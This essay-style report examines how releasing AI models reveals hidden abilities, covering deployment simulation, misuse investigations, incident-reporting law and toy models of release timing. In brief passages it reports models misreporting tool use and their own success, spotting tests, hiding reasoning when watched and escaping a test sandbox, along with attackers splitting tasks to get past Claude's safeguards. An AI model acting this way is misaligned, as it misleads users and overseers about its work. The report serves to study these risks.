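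Users' reactions contain some of the missing information. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then uses a reasoning model to judge whether ChatGPT was the cause. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for its models. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the macro deleted entire rows. Another waited for hours because ChatGPT said it would work in the background, which it could not do.

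This method finds faults that annoy people. It would usually miss a user delighted that the model can do something new, including something criminal. OpenAI did catch ChatGPT polishing messages that asked for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search picked up the conversation only because the messages expressed distress, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch".

### Old conversations as tests for new models

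Real conversations can also go into the tests of the next model. OpenAI described a first version of this approach in December 2025 and a fuller one, deployment simulation, the following June. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
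2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
4. Count the known kinds, and use their rates as forecasts.
5. After release, measure the same things in real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) examined 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools, in about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It reports that forecasts made by simulating deployment were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or about 7.

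Deployment simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which had caused trouble in the past. On the types of content that both methods covered, there were 13 cases across three releases in which the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. For GPT-5.4, though, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially.

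The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real product. The researchers estimate that if the two had matched exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

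Williams and colleagues registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release. They had not yet looked at the results, so they could not have adjusted the new predictions to fit. But OpenAI could not have used the April predictions to decide whether to release the model.

Models are less able to recognise deployment simulations than conventional laboratory tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, while it recognised at least 98.9% of each kind of conventional test. Simulation should therefore make it harder for a model to behave well only when it suspects a test. OpenAI has also extended the method to coding agents, using 120,000 sessions from its own staff and a model that imitates the tools. A separate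 model did no better than chance at telling these simulated sessions from real ones.

OpenAI puts the method's lower limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, so it cannot be expected to measure a behaviour that occurs once in a million. The limit is still lower than Clio's in the earlier example.

The method's main weakness for finding hidden abilities is that people asked the old model only for things they thought it might do. Once a better model comes out, they will try new things that aren't in the sample. OpenAI has so far searched the simulated answers for misbehaviour rather than new abilities, though it thinks the method could measure anything about a model's behaviour in use. A developer could look for requests that the old model failed and the new one completes, if it could check the answers. Early release would then help later testing, because the developer can collect those failed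 requests only by releasing the old model.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Misuse investigations begin with suspicious activity and trace it to the people responsible. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In mid-September 2025 the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The first targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

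The attackers had built a framework that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Humans chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based partly on the rate of requests, which peaked at several a second, faster than people could have made them.

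Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was so sustained. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting the attack. Anthropic did not say when the attack began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, which its warning came too late to prevent.

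Anthropic had known for some time that Claude was getting better at hacking, and its tests had shown these abilities doubling in six months. Anthropic says the speed with which attackers had put them to use at scale stood out. The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, which it connected to Claude. Public use therefore showed what a determined user would build around abilities the developer already knew about. It also showed that Claude often exaggerated its success and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic responded by improving its automatic detection of hacking and starting work on an early-warning system.

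The report names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as network addresses or samples of code, that other companies could search for in their own systems. Security researchers complained about this, and some doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic has the logs. The company also had an interest in the story, which it used to argue that defenders need Claude. It may have given its partners more detail in private, which would help them but would not let anyone else check the account.

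Such investigations have become routine. The 2025 report concerned one group. Malpedia, an online catalogue of research on malicious software, has an entry for Anthropic's September 2026 threat report that lists 37 labels of the type Anthropic gives to groups it tracks.

### Bounties and outside researchers

People can also report discoveries deliberately. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report specified kinds of fault. This suits software flaws and jailbreaks, because the finder can demonstrate the fault and the company can fix it. Bounties are poorly suited to unexpected abilities, because a company cannot offer a reward for an ability it has not imagined, and the people who most need to know about it may work elsewhere. The maintainers of Linux could repair the flaw that Sean Heelan found with o3, but o3's ability to find such flaws mattered to everyone who maintains software.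 They could learn of it because Heelan published an account of his experiment.

Researchers who want to make a systematic study of public use lack the developers' data. They can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. When Williams and colleagues ran their simulation on 100,000 of these conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The results still identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore get a rough idea of how common a known fault will be. But WildChat is a poor place to look for new abilities, because its users were talking to much older models. OpenAI also suspects that people who volunteer their chats leave out sensitive subjects.

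Testing firms that work for a developer may have better access, but they have more to lose by speaking out. California's AI law protects certain employees who report dangers, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

### What the law requires developers to report

That law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out what counts as a "critical safety incident":

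- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff describe as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around safety controls.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

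The law's definition of a reportable incident fits its stated purpose poorly. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) says in its opening findings that reporting lets the government respond if dangerous "advanced capabilities emerge". Yet most of the definition requires that someone has already been harmed. A developer that finds an alarming new ability in its users' conversations before anyone is hurt would normally have no incident to report. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk. These might mention such an ability, but they concern models' use inside the company.

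The definition did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the type of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

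Even a reported incident may stay within the government. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, runs a confidential website where developers and members of the public can submit reports. California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records act. Officials can send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. That list does not include the hospitals, banks or software maintainers who might need to defend themselves. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the legislature receives an anonymised summary each year.

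The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident is wider than California's and includes serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But here too something must have gone wrong, so discovering a new ability does not by itself require a report.

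California may soon expand its reporting requirements. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and a power to order dangerous models shut down (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). These proposals are not yet binding.

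### Where discoveries get lost

Release adds to public knowledge only when a discovery reaches one of these channels and somebody passes it on. The channels work best for frequent faults in ordinary chat, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which users complain about and the developer can see. They work much less well for rare abilities that are valuable to whoever finds them.

A fraudster has reason to keep quiet about what an AI system can do, and so does a legitimate business that has found a way to use one to do its work at half the cost. The business may tell nobody for years, and a developer that notices what the business is doing may owe it confidentiality. Criminals can also split a job between several companies' models, so that no developer sees all of it.

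Developers do not observe many of their specialised users. Clio's published results exclude all business customers and everyone who connects to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic includes some of the interface traffic in its safety searches, but not that of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT left out business customers, the programming interface, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed their data to be used. The customers most likely to be missing, such as law firms and engineering companies, are also more likely than casual users to discover that a model can do expert work.

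A developer that finds something decides how much to publish, unless the law requires a report. It may have good reasons for silence, since a detailed account of an attack can teach others to repeat it. A private warning to the affected companies may then do more good than a public one. But outsiders cannot tell this discretion from concealment. KQED noted that, as of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping from their test environments. The others may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them.

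When people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, the developer doesn't see their conversations, so it cannot run Clio, replay old conversations or ban an account. If the spies of 2025 had used a downloaded model, no developer would have seen their requests, and the victims would have had to detect the attack themselves. Outside researchers can study an open model more freely than a closed one, and many publish what they find, but other users' discoveries become known only if those users choose to share them.

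## How step size and timing affect society's ability to adapt

People who learn of a new AI ability still need time to respond to it. A bank that learns AI models can imitate its customers' voices has to choose another way to verify callers, pay for it and train its staff. The fourth premise of the release argument is that society makes such changes more easily in several small steps than in one large one. OpenAI bases its release policy on this idea.

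### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) explained the company's plan to release increasingly powerful systems and gain experience with each, because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". It described AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would give people time to understand the technology, feel its benefits and drawbacks, adjust the economy and pass laws while the stakes were still fairly low. It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without experience was very difficult.

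A second statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by March 2025, contrasts two ways AI might develop. In a "discontinuous world", AI goes from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single moment. Developers can only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, which is how OpenAI now explains withholding GPT-2. In a "continuous world", AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI has come to believe that progress is continuous, in which case it thinks deployment helps safety.

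Iterative deployment is meant to teach the developer and let society adapt, but a release can do one without the other. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. The company says the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but people outside OpenAI could not begin to adapt until the company described what had happened.

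Both statements allow exceptions. In 2023 OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the drawbacks of release, such as helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. It also said that AI developers may need to slow down together at critical moments to give society time to adapt. In 2025 it said it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies the model had developed. So OpenAI did not claim that releasing models one after another would always keep the pace manageable.

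### The objection that continuity is assumed

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions. But in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he argues that OpenAI is far too confident that progress will be continuous. He thinks there have already been several jumps, and lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among the candidates from OpenAI alone. He expects the most important jumps to come in the future, when precautions that worked for one model stop working for the next. That could easily happen just as models become capable enough for a failure to be very dangerous, since greater capability may cause both. He thinks iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

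He also rejects the lesson that OpenAI drew from GPT-2. The fears about that model proved unfounded, but nobody knew this beforehand, and a cautious release was a way to find out. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, likewise praised most of the 2025 text but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

Whether progress looks continuous depends on what one measures. GPT-3's arithmetic scores showed that one skill can improve suddenly while a model's average error falls smoothly. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #162*, a 2026 leak revealed that Anthropic was keeping a new model, Mythos, inside the company and believed it to be a "step change" in hacking ability. A hospital's security staff could not have foreseen that from a smooth curve on a general index. OpenAI's policy depends on a narrower kind of continuity, in which the precautions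 and habits people developed for one model mostly still work for the next. OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

OpenAI says people judged the release of ChatGPT good or bad for safety depending on whether they expected progress to be continuous. Mowshowitz replies that the release's main effect was to start a rush of investment and interest in language models, which has little to do with whether progress is continuous. A release can therefore make the next step arrive sooner, and a developer that releases each model as soon as it is ready makes rivals more likely to do the same.

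### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

Society can also learn what models can do from people who test them and publish the results. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended this practice in 2023 at the request of the testing team that later became METR. He argued that ignorance of models' abilities was more dangerous than publishing them, though he accepted that publication might attract money and speed up progress, as some people who feared powerful AI thought it would. Developers who underestimate a model protect it too little against theft, or wrongly assume that it cannot tell a test from real use. He thought governments respond mainly to what AI can demonstrably do. Publication helps outsiders most, because developers already have a good sense of their models' abilities. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from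 faster progress.

Christiano argued in part that underinvestment in agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, could create an overhang. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models and may have been spending far less on turning them into agents. If so, easy improvements to agents would pile up, and a later burst of investment would bring them all at once. Making those improvements early would leave fewer to make later, so progress would then be slower. Christiano guessed that each day of progress gained now through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day.

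This trade is worthwhile if the time regained later is worth more than the time lost now. If each day lost now gives back *r* days later, and a later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the condition is

*r* × *v* > 1

With Christiano's *r* of 0.5, the trade is worthwhile only if a later day is worth more than twice as much as a day now. He put *v* at about 2 for technical safety research, because researchers will be able to study the dangerous systems directly, and higher for policy. He therefore thought the overall effect could be good or bad. He considered values of *r* from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. At 0.9, a later day needs to be worth only slightly more than a day now, and at 0 the trade is never worthwhile.

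Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that sharing information about capabilities was probably still good overall, but he disagreed that better agents would make AI safer. Christiano's view depended on agents working through written steps that people can follow. Habryka expected developers to get the best results by training agents on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would produce systems that are hard to check. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, much as Habryka expected, though their models still write out reasoning, as Christiano expected. That reasoning may not accurately show how the model works. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

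Christiano also gives a different account of how people discovered chain-of-thought prompting. He says several people found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, but it did not spread, partly because few people had access to the model and partly because it did not yet work very well. If he is right, the technique was already known for most of the time between the GPT-3 paper and the published research. Wider access might have spread it sooner, but so might a better way of publishing what early users had found. His argument for sharing knowledge does not require public release. A developer can publish test results for a model that outsiders cannot use, although those results will include only what the testers thought to look for.

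### A toy model of small and large steps

At a given rate of progress, smaller steps require more frequent releases. Suppose the ability of the best models grows by 15 points a year on some index, and a developer releases each new model as soon as it is ready. Each step is 2.5 points if the developer releases a model every two months, and 10 points if it releases one every eight months. This is a toy model, because nobody has measured how hard it is to adapt and one number cannot describe everything a model can do.

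With steps of size *s*, there are 15/*s* releases a year. If society pays a cost *C*(*s*) to adapt to each one, the total for the year is

(15/*s*) × *C*(*s*)

If the cost of a step grows with its square, the total is 15*s*, so larger steps cost more. If the cost is proportional to the step, *s* cancels out and the total is 15 whatever the schedule. Two other rules give different results again:

| Cost of adapting to one step | Yearly total, steps of 2.5 | Yearly total, steps of 10 |
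|---|---|---|
| Square of the step | 37.5 | 150 |
| Proportional to the step | 15 | 15 |
| Square root of the step | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 25 plus the square of the step | 187.5 | 187.5 |

OpenAI's policy makes most sense under the square rule, which fits cases where people can absorb a small change with their existing staff and habits, but a large one overwhelms them. A school can adjust its homework if AI gets slightly better at essays. If AI goes from useless to excellent at every subject over one summer, the school may have to replace its whole system of assessment at once, while every other school competes for the same help.

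The proportional rule fits work that comes in separate pieces. If AI finds 1,000 flaws in a company's software and each takes a day to repair, the company needs 1,000 days of work whether AI finds them in six batches or two. Under the square-root rule, a few large steps take less total work than many small ones because people can deal with many changes together.

The last rule adds a fixed burden of 25 to every release, for tasks such as retraining staff and repeating safety checks. The yearly total is then lowest, at 150, when each step is 5 points, or one release every four months. Releases can therefore be too frequent as well as too rare. Without evidence about which rule holds, we cannot infer from the growth of AI's abilities alone that small steps are easier.

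None of these rules describes a danger that appears only above a certain level. If a model becomes able to plan a major attack at 80 points, some release will cross that line on either schedule. The advantage of smaller steps is that the first model over the line exceeds it by an average of 1.25 points instead of 5. But with a release every two months, the public also gets the dangerous ability sooner, an average of one month after the developer first could have built it, compared with four months on the slower schedule. The extra three months help only if someone knows the danger is coming and prepares for it.

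### Constant and irregular delays

Delaying every model by the same amount leaves the steps between public releases the same size. Suppose the developer in the toy model keeps every model for six months before releasing it. The public's best model will then always be 7.5 points behind the developer's, but a new one will still arrive every two months and will still be 2.5 points better than the last. The public waits eight months instead of two for the first release under this policy, but that release is also a 2.5-point improvement.

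ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies would not be pacing AI if they kept new models longer before releasing them, because abilities would grow as fast as before.

Large jumps happen when a developer delays releases irregularly and then catches up. If the developer releases models in the second and fourth months of a year, withholds the next three, and releases its newest in the twelfth month, the steps are 2.5, 2.5 and 10 points. Ability still grows by 15 points, but under the square rule the difficulty of adapting is 112.5, three times the 37.5 of the regular schedule.

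A constant delay can also end suddenly if the developer abandons it when a rival releases something better, or if a thief steals the newest model. The public, or the thief, would then get six months of progress at once. Commercial pressure makes a delay hard to maintain. 80,000 Hours notes that a company holding back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week.

Real delays have varied. OpenAI waited more than six months to release GPT-4 in order to study the model, according to its *Our approach to AI safety*. ChatGPT came out during that wait and served as an intermediate step for the public. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* reports that governments temporarily stopped access to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 in 2026. An interruption like this leads to a larger step if the developer keeps training and releases a newer model when the interruption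 ends.

Even a perfectly regular release schedule controls only how much models' abilities change with each release. When a model has undiscovered abilities, the size of the change people have to adapt to depends on when someone finds those abilities and how the news spreads. Users may take months to find an ability and then all hear about it in a day. ChatGPT's model was only moderately better than those already on sale, but the public experienced it as a leap.

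### What adapting consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or how widely it has spread. This excludes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and restricting who can use it. The paper calls such measures capability-modifying and considers them necessary but insufficient, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups can afford to build a model, supervising them all becomes harder.

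Their framework follows a harm from its cause to its consequences and identifies three places to intervene. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secret designs:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could hide its staff's contact details, and the state could punish such attacks.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Staff could learn to recognise false emails, and the manufacturer could require a second person's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
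- **Remedy** limits the damage once an attack has succeeded. The manufacturer could have put misleading documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief sells.

To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a cycle, since the check may reveal a further risk, and they call a society resilient if it completes the cycle well. A society can learn about a risk long before a release. For example, DARPA, an American defence research agency, and its health counterpart paid for work to protect infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding software flaws.

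The last part of the cycle is often the slowest. Society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues list several obstacles, including institutions that lack the money or skill to act, countries that fail to cooperate, and poor communication between governments, companies and the public. They recommend staged release to gain time, but warn that some harm may become permanent before anyone can respond, for example if sudden mass unemployment destabilises a society.

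How much an organization or person benefits from small steps depends on how long they take to adapt. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to agree on a new security system, buy it and install it. In the toy model, AI's abilities grow by 22.5 points in that time, whether the growth comes in nine small steps or in two large ones and part of a third, so the hospital has to plan for the total. A person who can learn to use a new model in a weekend can adapt to each release before the next. Small steps therefore help individuals and small firms more than governments, hospitals and power companies, which need slower growth or an earlier warning.

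### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes a way to think about that warning. She accepts that AI may soon help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, but doubts that governments could keep the ability from them for good. The best model at any time is expensive to build, but an existing level of ability quickly becomes cheap to copy. She writes that it often takes only a couple of years before something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

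Toner calls the time before an ability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. In the simplest terms,

length of the buffer = date of wide availability − date of a clear forecast

During the buffer, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For hacking, Toner suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equally good ones, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks faster. The buffer can be lengthened if developers delay wide availability or testers recognise the danger earlier.

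An undiscovered ability can eliminate the buffer. If nobody knows that a model can do something dangerous, nobody starts to prepare, however long the developer withholds the model. In the worst case Toner mentions, a new technique suddenly makes models that are already widespread much better at hacking, which leaves no buffer.

One reason to release a model on the developer's own servers before anyone publishes one of similar ability as open weights is that users may reveal dangerous abilities while the developer can still block them. One Useful Thing puts the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, so defenders who learned of an ability on the day of a closed release would have about that long to prepare. They would have that time only if the closed model's safeguards held, since anyone who got around them would have the ability immediately.

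Withholding the closed model for six months could lengthen the buffer to between 12 and 18 months, provided the developer finds the ability straight away and tells defenders about it. The delay would also slow competitors, though nobody knows by how much, because they learn from the model after its release. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies learn a great deal from released American models, for example by training their own on the outputs. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

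The buffers may also be getting shorter. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year. At that rate the cost halves roughly every ten weeks, and an attack that needs $10,000 worth of AI today would need $250 worth in a year. The figure is the company's rough average over several years and is a weak guide to the cost of any particular ability.

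Toner acknowledges that her strategy may fail because the buffers may be too short if several dangers arrive within a few years or if utilities prove unable to improve their security. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because it has no experience of machines more capable than itself.

### Whether access leads to adaptation

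OpenAI often links access with adaptation. *Built for broad benefit* argues that widely shared power makes societies "more resilient, adaptable, and free". But the company's own data on the adoption gap, the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for, show that access alone may achieve little.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) estimates how intensively people use ChatGPT by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces while working out an answer. Harder questions usually need more of them. The main comparison covers only Plus subscribers, so that everyone has the same models and tools. A "power user" at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical Plus user.

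Across the more than 70 countries in the report, people in the leading ones used three times as many reasoning tokens each as people in those furthest behind. Wealth does not fully explain this gap, since Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search.

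The sevenfold difference is a poor measure of the adoption gap. It compares users with one another, and perhaps none of them is near the limit of what the model can do. OpenAI acknowledges this and thinks the true gap is larger. But the difference may also reflect what people need. Someone who writes two letters a week has no use for seven times as much reasoning, and most popular products have a few customers who use them far more than the rest. A model that needed fewer tokens for the same answer would also make use look less intense.

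Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that the figures cannot show that heavier use makes people or countries more productive. OpenAI does not see how much people use other companies' models, and the employees who have never tried data analysis may have no data to analyse. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which users of advanced features reported saving more time, but the programmers in METR's trial also reported saving time even though the tools had slowed them down.

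Despite its faults, the comparison shows that people with identical access use a model very differently. OpenAI distinguishes access from "agency", the ability and incentive to put AI to serious use. Companies have a similar problem. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but the use of agents was in single digits in almost every business function. By August 2025, generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. Before a company can get much more from AI, it has to connect the models to its own data, redesign its procedures and decide who is responsible for the results. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* notes that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and that spending on this kind of change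 can reduce measured output before raising it.

People can use AI more without adapting to its dangers. A bank whose staff write every report with ChatGPT may be as easy to defraud as before. Familiarity probably helps, because people who have seen a model write a convincing letter will be less inclined to trust such letters. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) is right that many people need to explore AI tools to find surprising new uses. But if most customers never open the advanced tools, a release will reveal fewer hidden abilities than one would expect from the number of users.

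### Commercial interests in releasing and in slowing down

OpenAI earns money when people use its models, so both of its arguments suit its business. The case for iterative deployment supports releasing products, and the reports on the adoption gap recommend using them more. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that learning from real use fits the company's commercial strategy. The link is clearer in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026). George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments programmes in education, health and other fields. His article warns that countries may fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse, then presents those programmes as a way to catch up. OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence, though it does not make the arguments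 wrong.

Slowing down can also be profitable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to "pace the frontier" so that safety research could keep up. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the business analyst Ben Thompson (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but that the proposal is also convenient for the leading companies. He argues that models have improved so quickly that they have created several overhangs that cause problems for these companies, and that slower improvement would reduce them. The National similarly concludes that a slowdown would give business customers time to make use of the AI they already have. 80,000 Hours points out that people could keep finding new uses for existing models even if companies stopped building stronger ones.

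In the toy model, a delay before release is no substitute for slower growth in abilities. Suppose abilities grow by 15 points a year while people's use of them advances by 10, so the adoption gap widens by 5. If companies halved the growth in abilities to 7.5 points and use advanced as before, the gap would shrink by 2.5 points a year. A constant six-month delay before release would make the gap between the abilities of public models and people's use of them 7.5 points smaller than without the delay, but once the delay was in place, the gap would still widen by 5 points a year.

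## Restricted release: what it prevents and what it leaves undiscovered

Delaying a model's release may keep a dangerous ability from attackers while defenders prepare, even if the delay doesn't slow AI progress. Public release reveals hidden abilities because many different people try the model, but some of them are criminals and spies, who will use what they find for as long as they can without being noticed.

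A few attackers can matter a great deal, because they look harder for harmful abilities than other users do. Suppose that 1% of a model's users are attackers, and that each attacker is 20 times as likely as an ordinary user to come across a particular dangerous ability on any given day. The chance that an attacker finds it first is

(0.01 × 20) ÷ (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. The numbers are invented, and they leave out ordinary users who get there first but don't recognise or report what they have found, which gives attackers more time. A developer that gives the model only to vetted partners can bring the chance close to zero. But with far fewer people looking, the ability may stay hidden until another company releases a model that has it too.

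### Why hacking and biology differ

Attackers and defenders of software search for the same existing flaws. A company that uses a model to search its own code can repair the flaws it finds and send the repairs to customers over the internet. In its account of the safeguards on one of its models, Anthropic cites the security profession's long-standing view that finding and responsibly reporting flaws helps defenders more than attackers. A head start of a few weeks can therefore be valuable, because defenders can use the same dangerous ability to find and repair flaws.

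If a model could help someone make a more dangerous virus, defenders with the same model could not send everyone a repair, as they can with software. They would have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first vaccines tested in large trials that December, which was exceptionally fast. The broader defences that Helen Toner recommends, such as screening orders for DNA and detecting outbreaks sooner, depend more on money and laws than on access to the newest model. Giving vetted partners a few weeks with a biological ability would therefore achieve much less than it would in software security, so the case for blocking the ability indefinitely is stronger.

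The difference is one of degree, because software fixes also take time to reach people. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in Linux that Anthropic found and reported. Linux's developers fixed it in mid-October, but at the end of the month the makers of Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions, were still working on their own fixes. By then a security researcher had seen someone scanning the internet, apparently for machines with this flaw. Attackers can learn where a flaw is from the published fix, so finding it first helps defenders only if they install the fix quickly.

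### Why hosted models can be withdrawn and open weights cannot

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, or block a newly discovered misuse for everyone at once. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers less than five hours after receiving a government order. After either step, an attacker who already has working attack code still has it, and a competitor who has trained another model on the answers still has that model.

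Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can't control the copies. People can get more out of the same parameters with each new elicitation technique, often cheaply, as the survey by Davidson and colleagues showed.

Suppose researchers publish four new techniques a year, and each has a 5% chance of making a particular open model dangerous. Over three years, the chance that at least one of the twelve does so is

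1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

The developer of a hosted model faces the same 46% chance, but can respond to each technique by adding a safeguard or withdrawing the model. If the model is open, each technique works on every downloaded copy, including those whose owners have removed the safeguards by fine-tuning.

An old open model may hardly matter once newer models can do the same things. Being unable to withdraw an open model therefore does the most harm when the model is ahead of everything else that attackers can get, or when the world still has no defence years later against what it can do.

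### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

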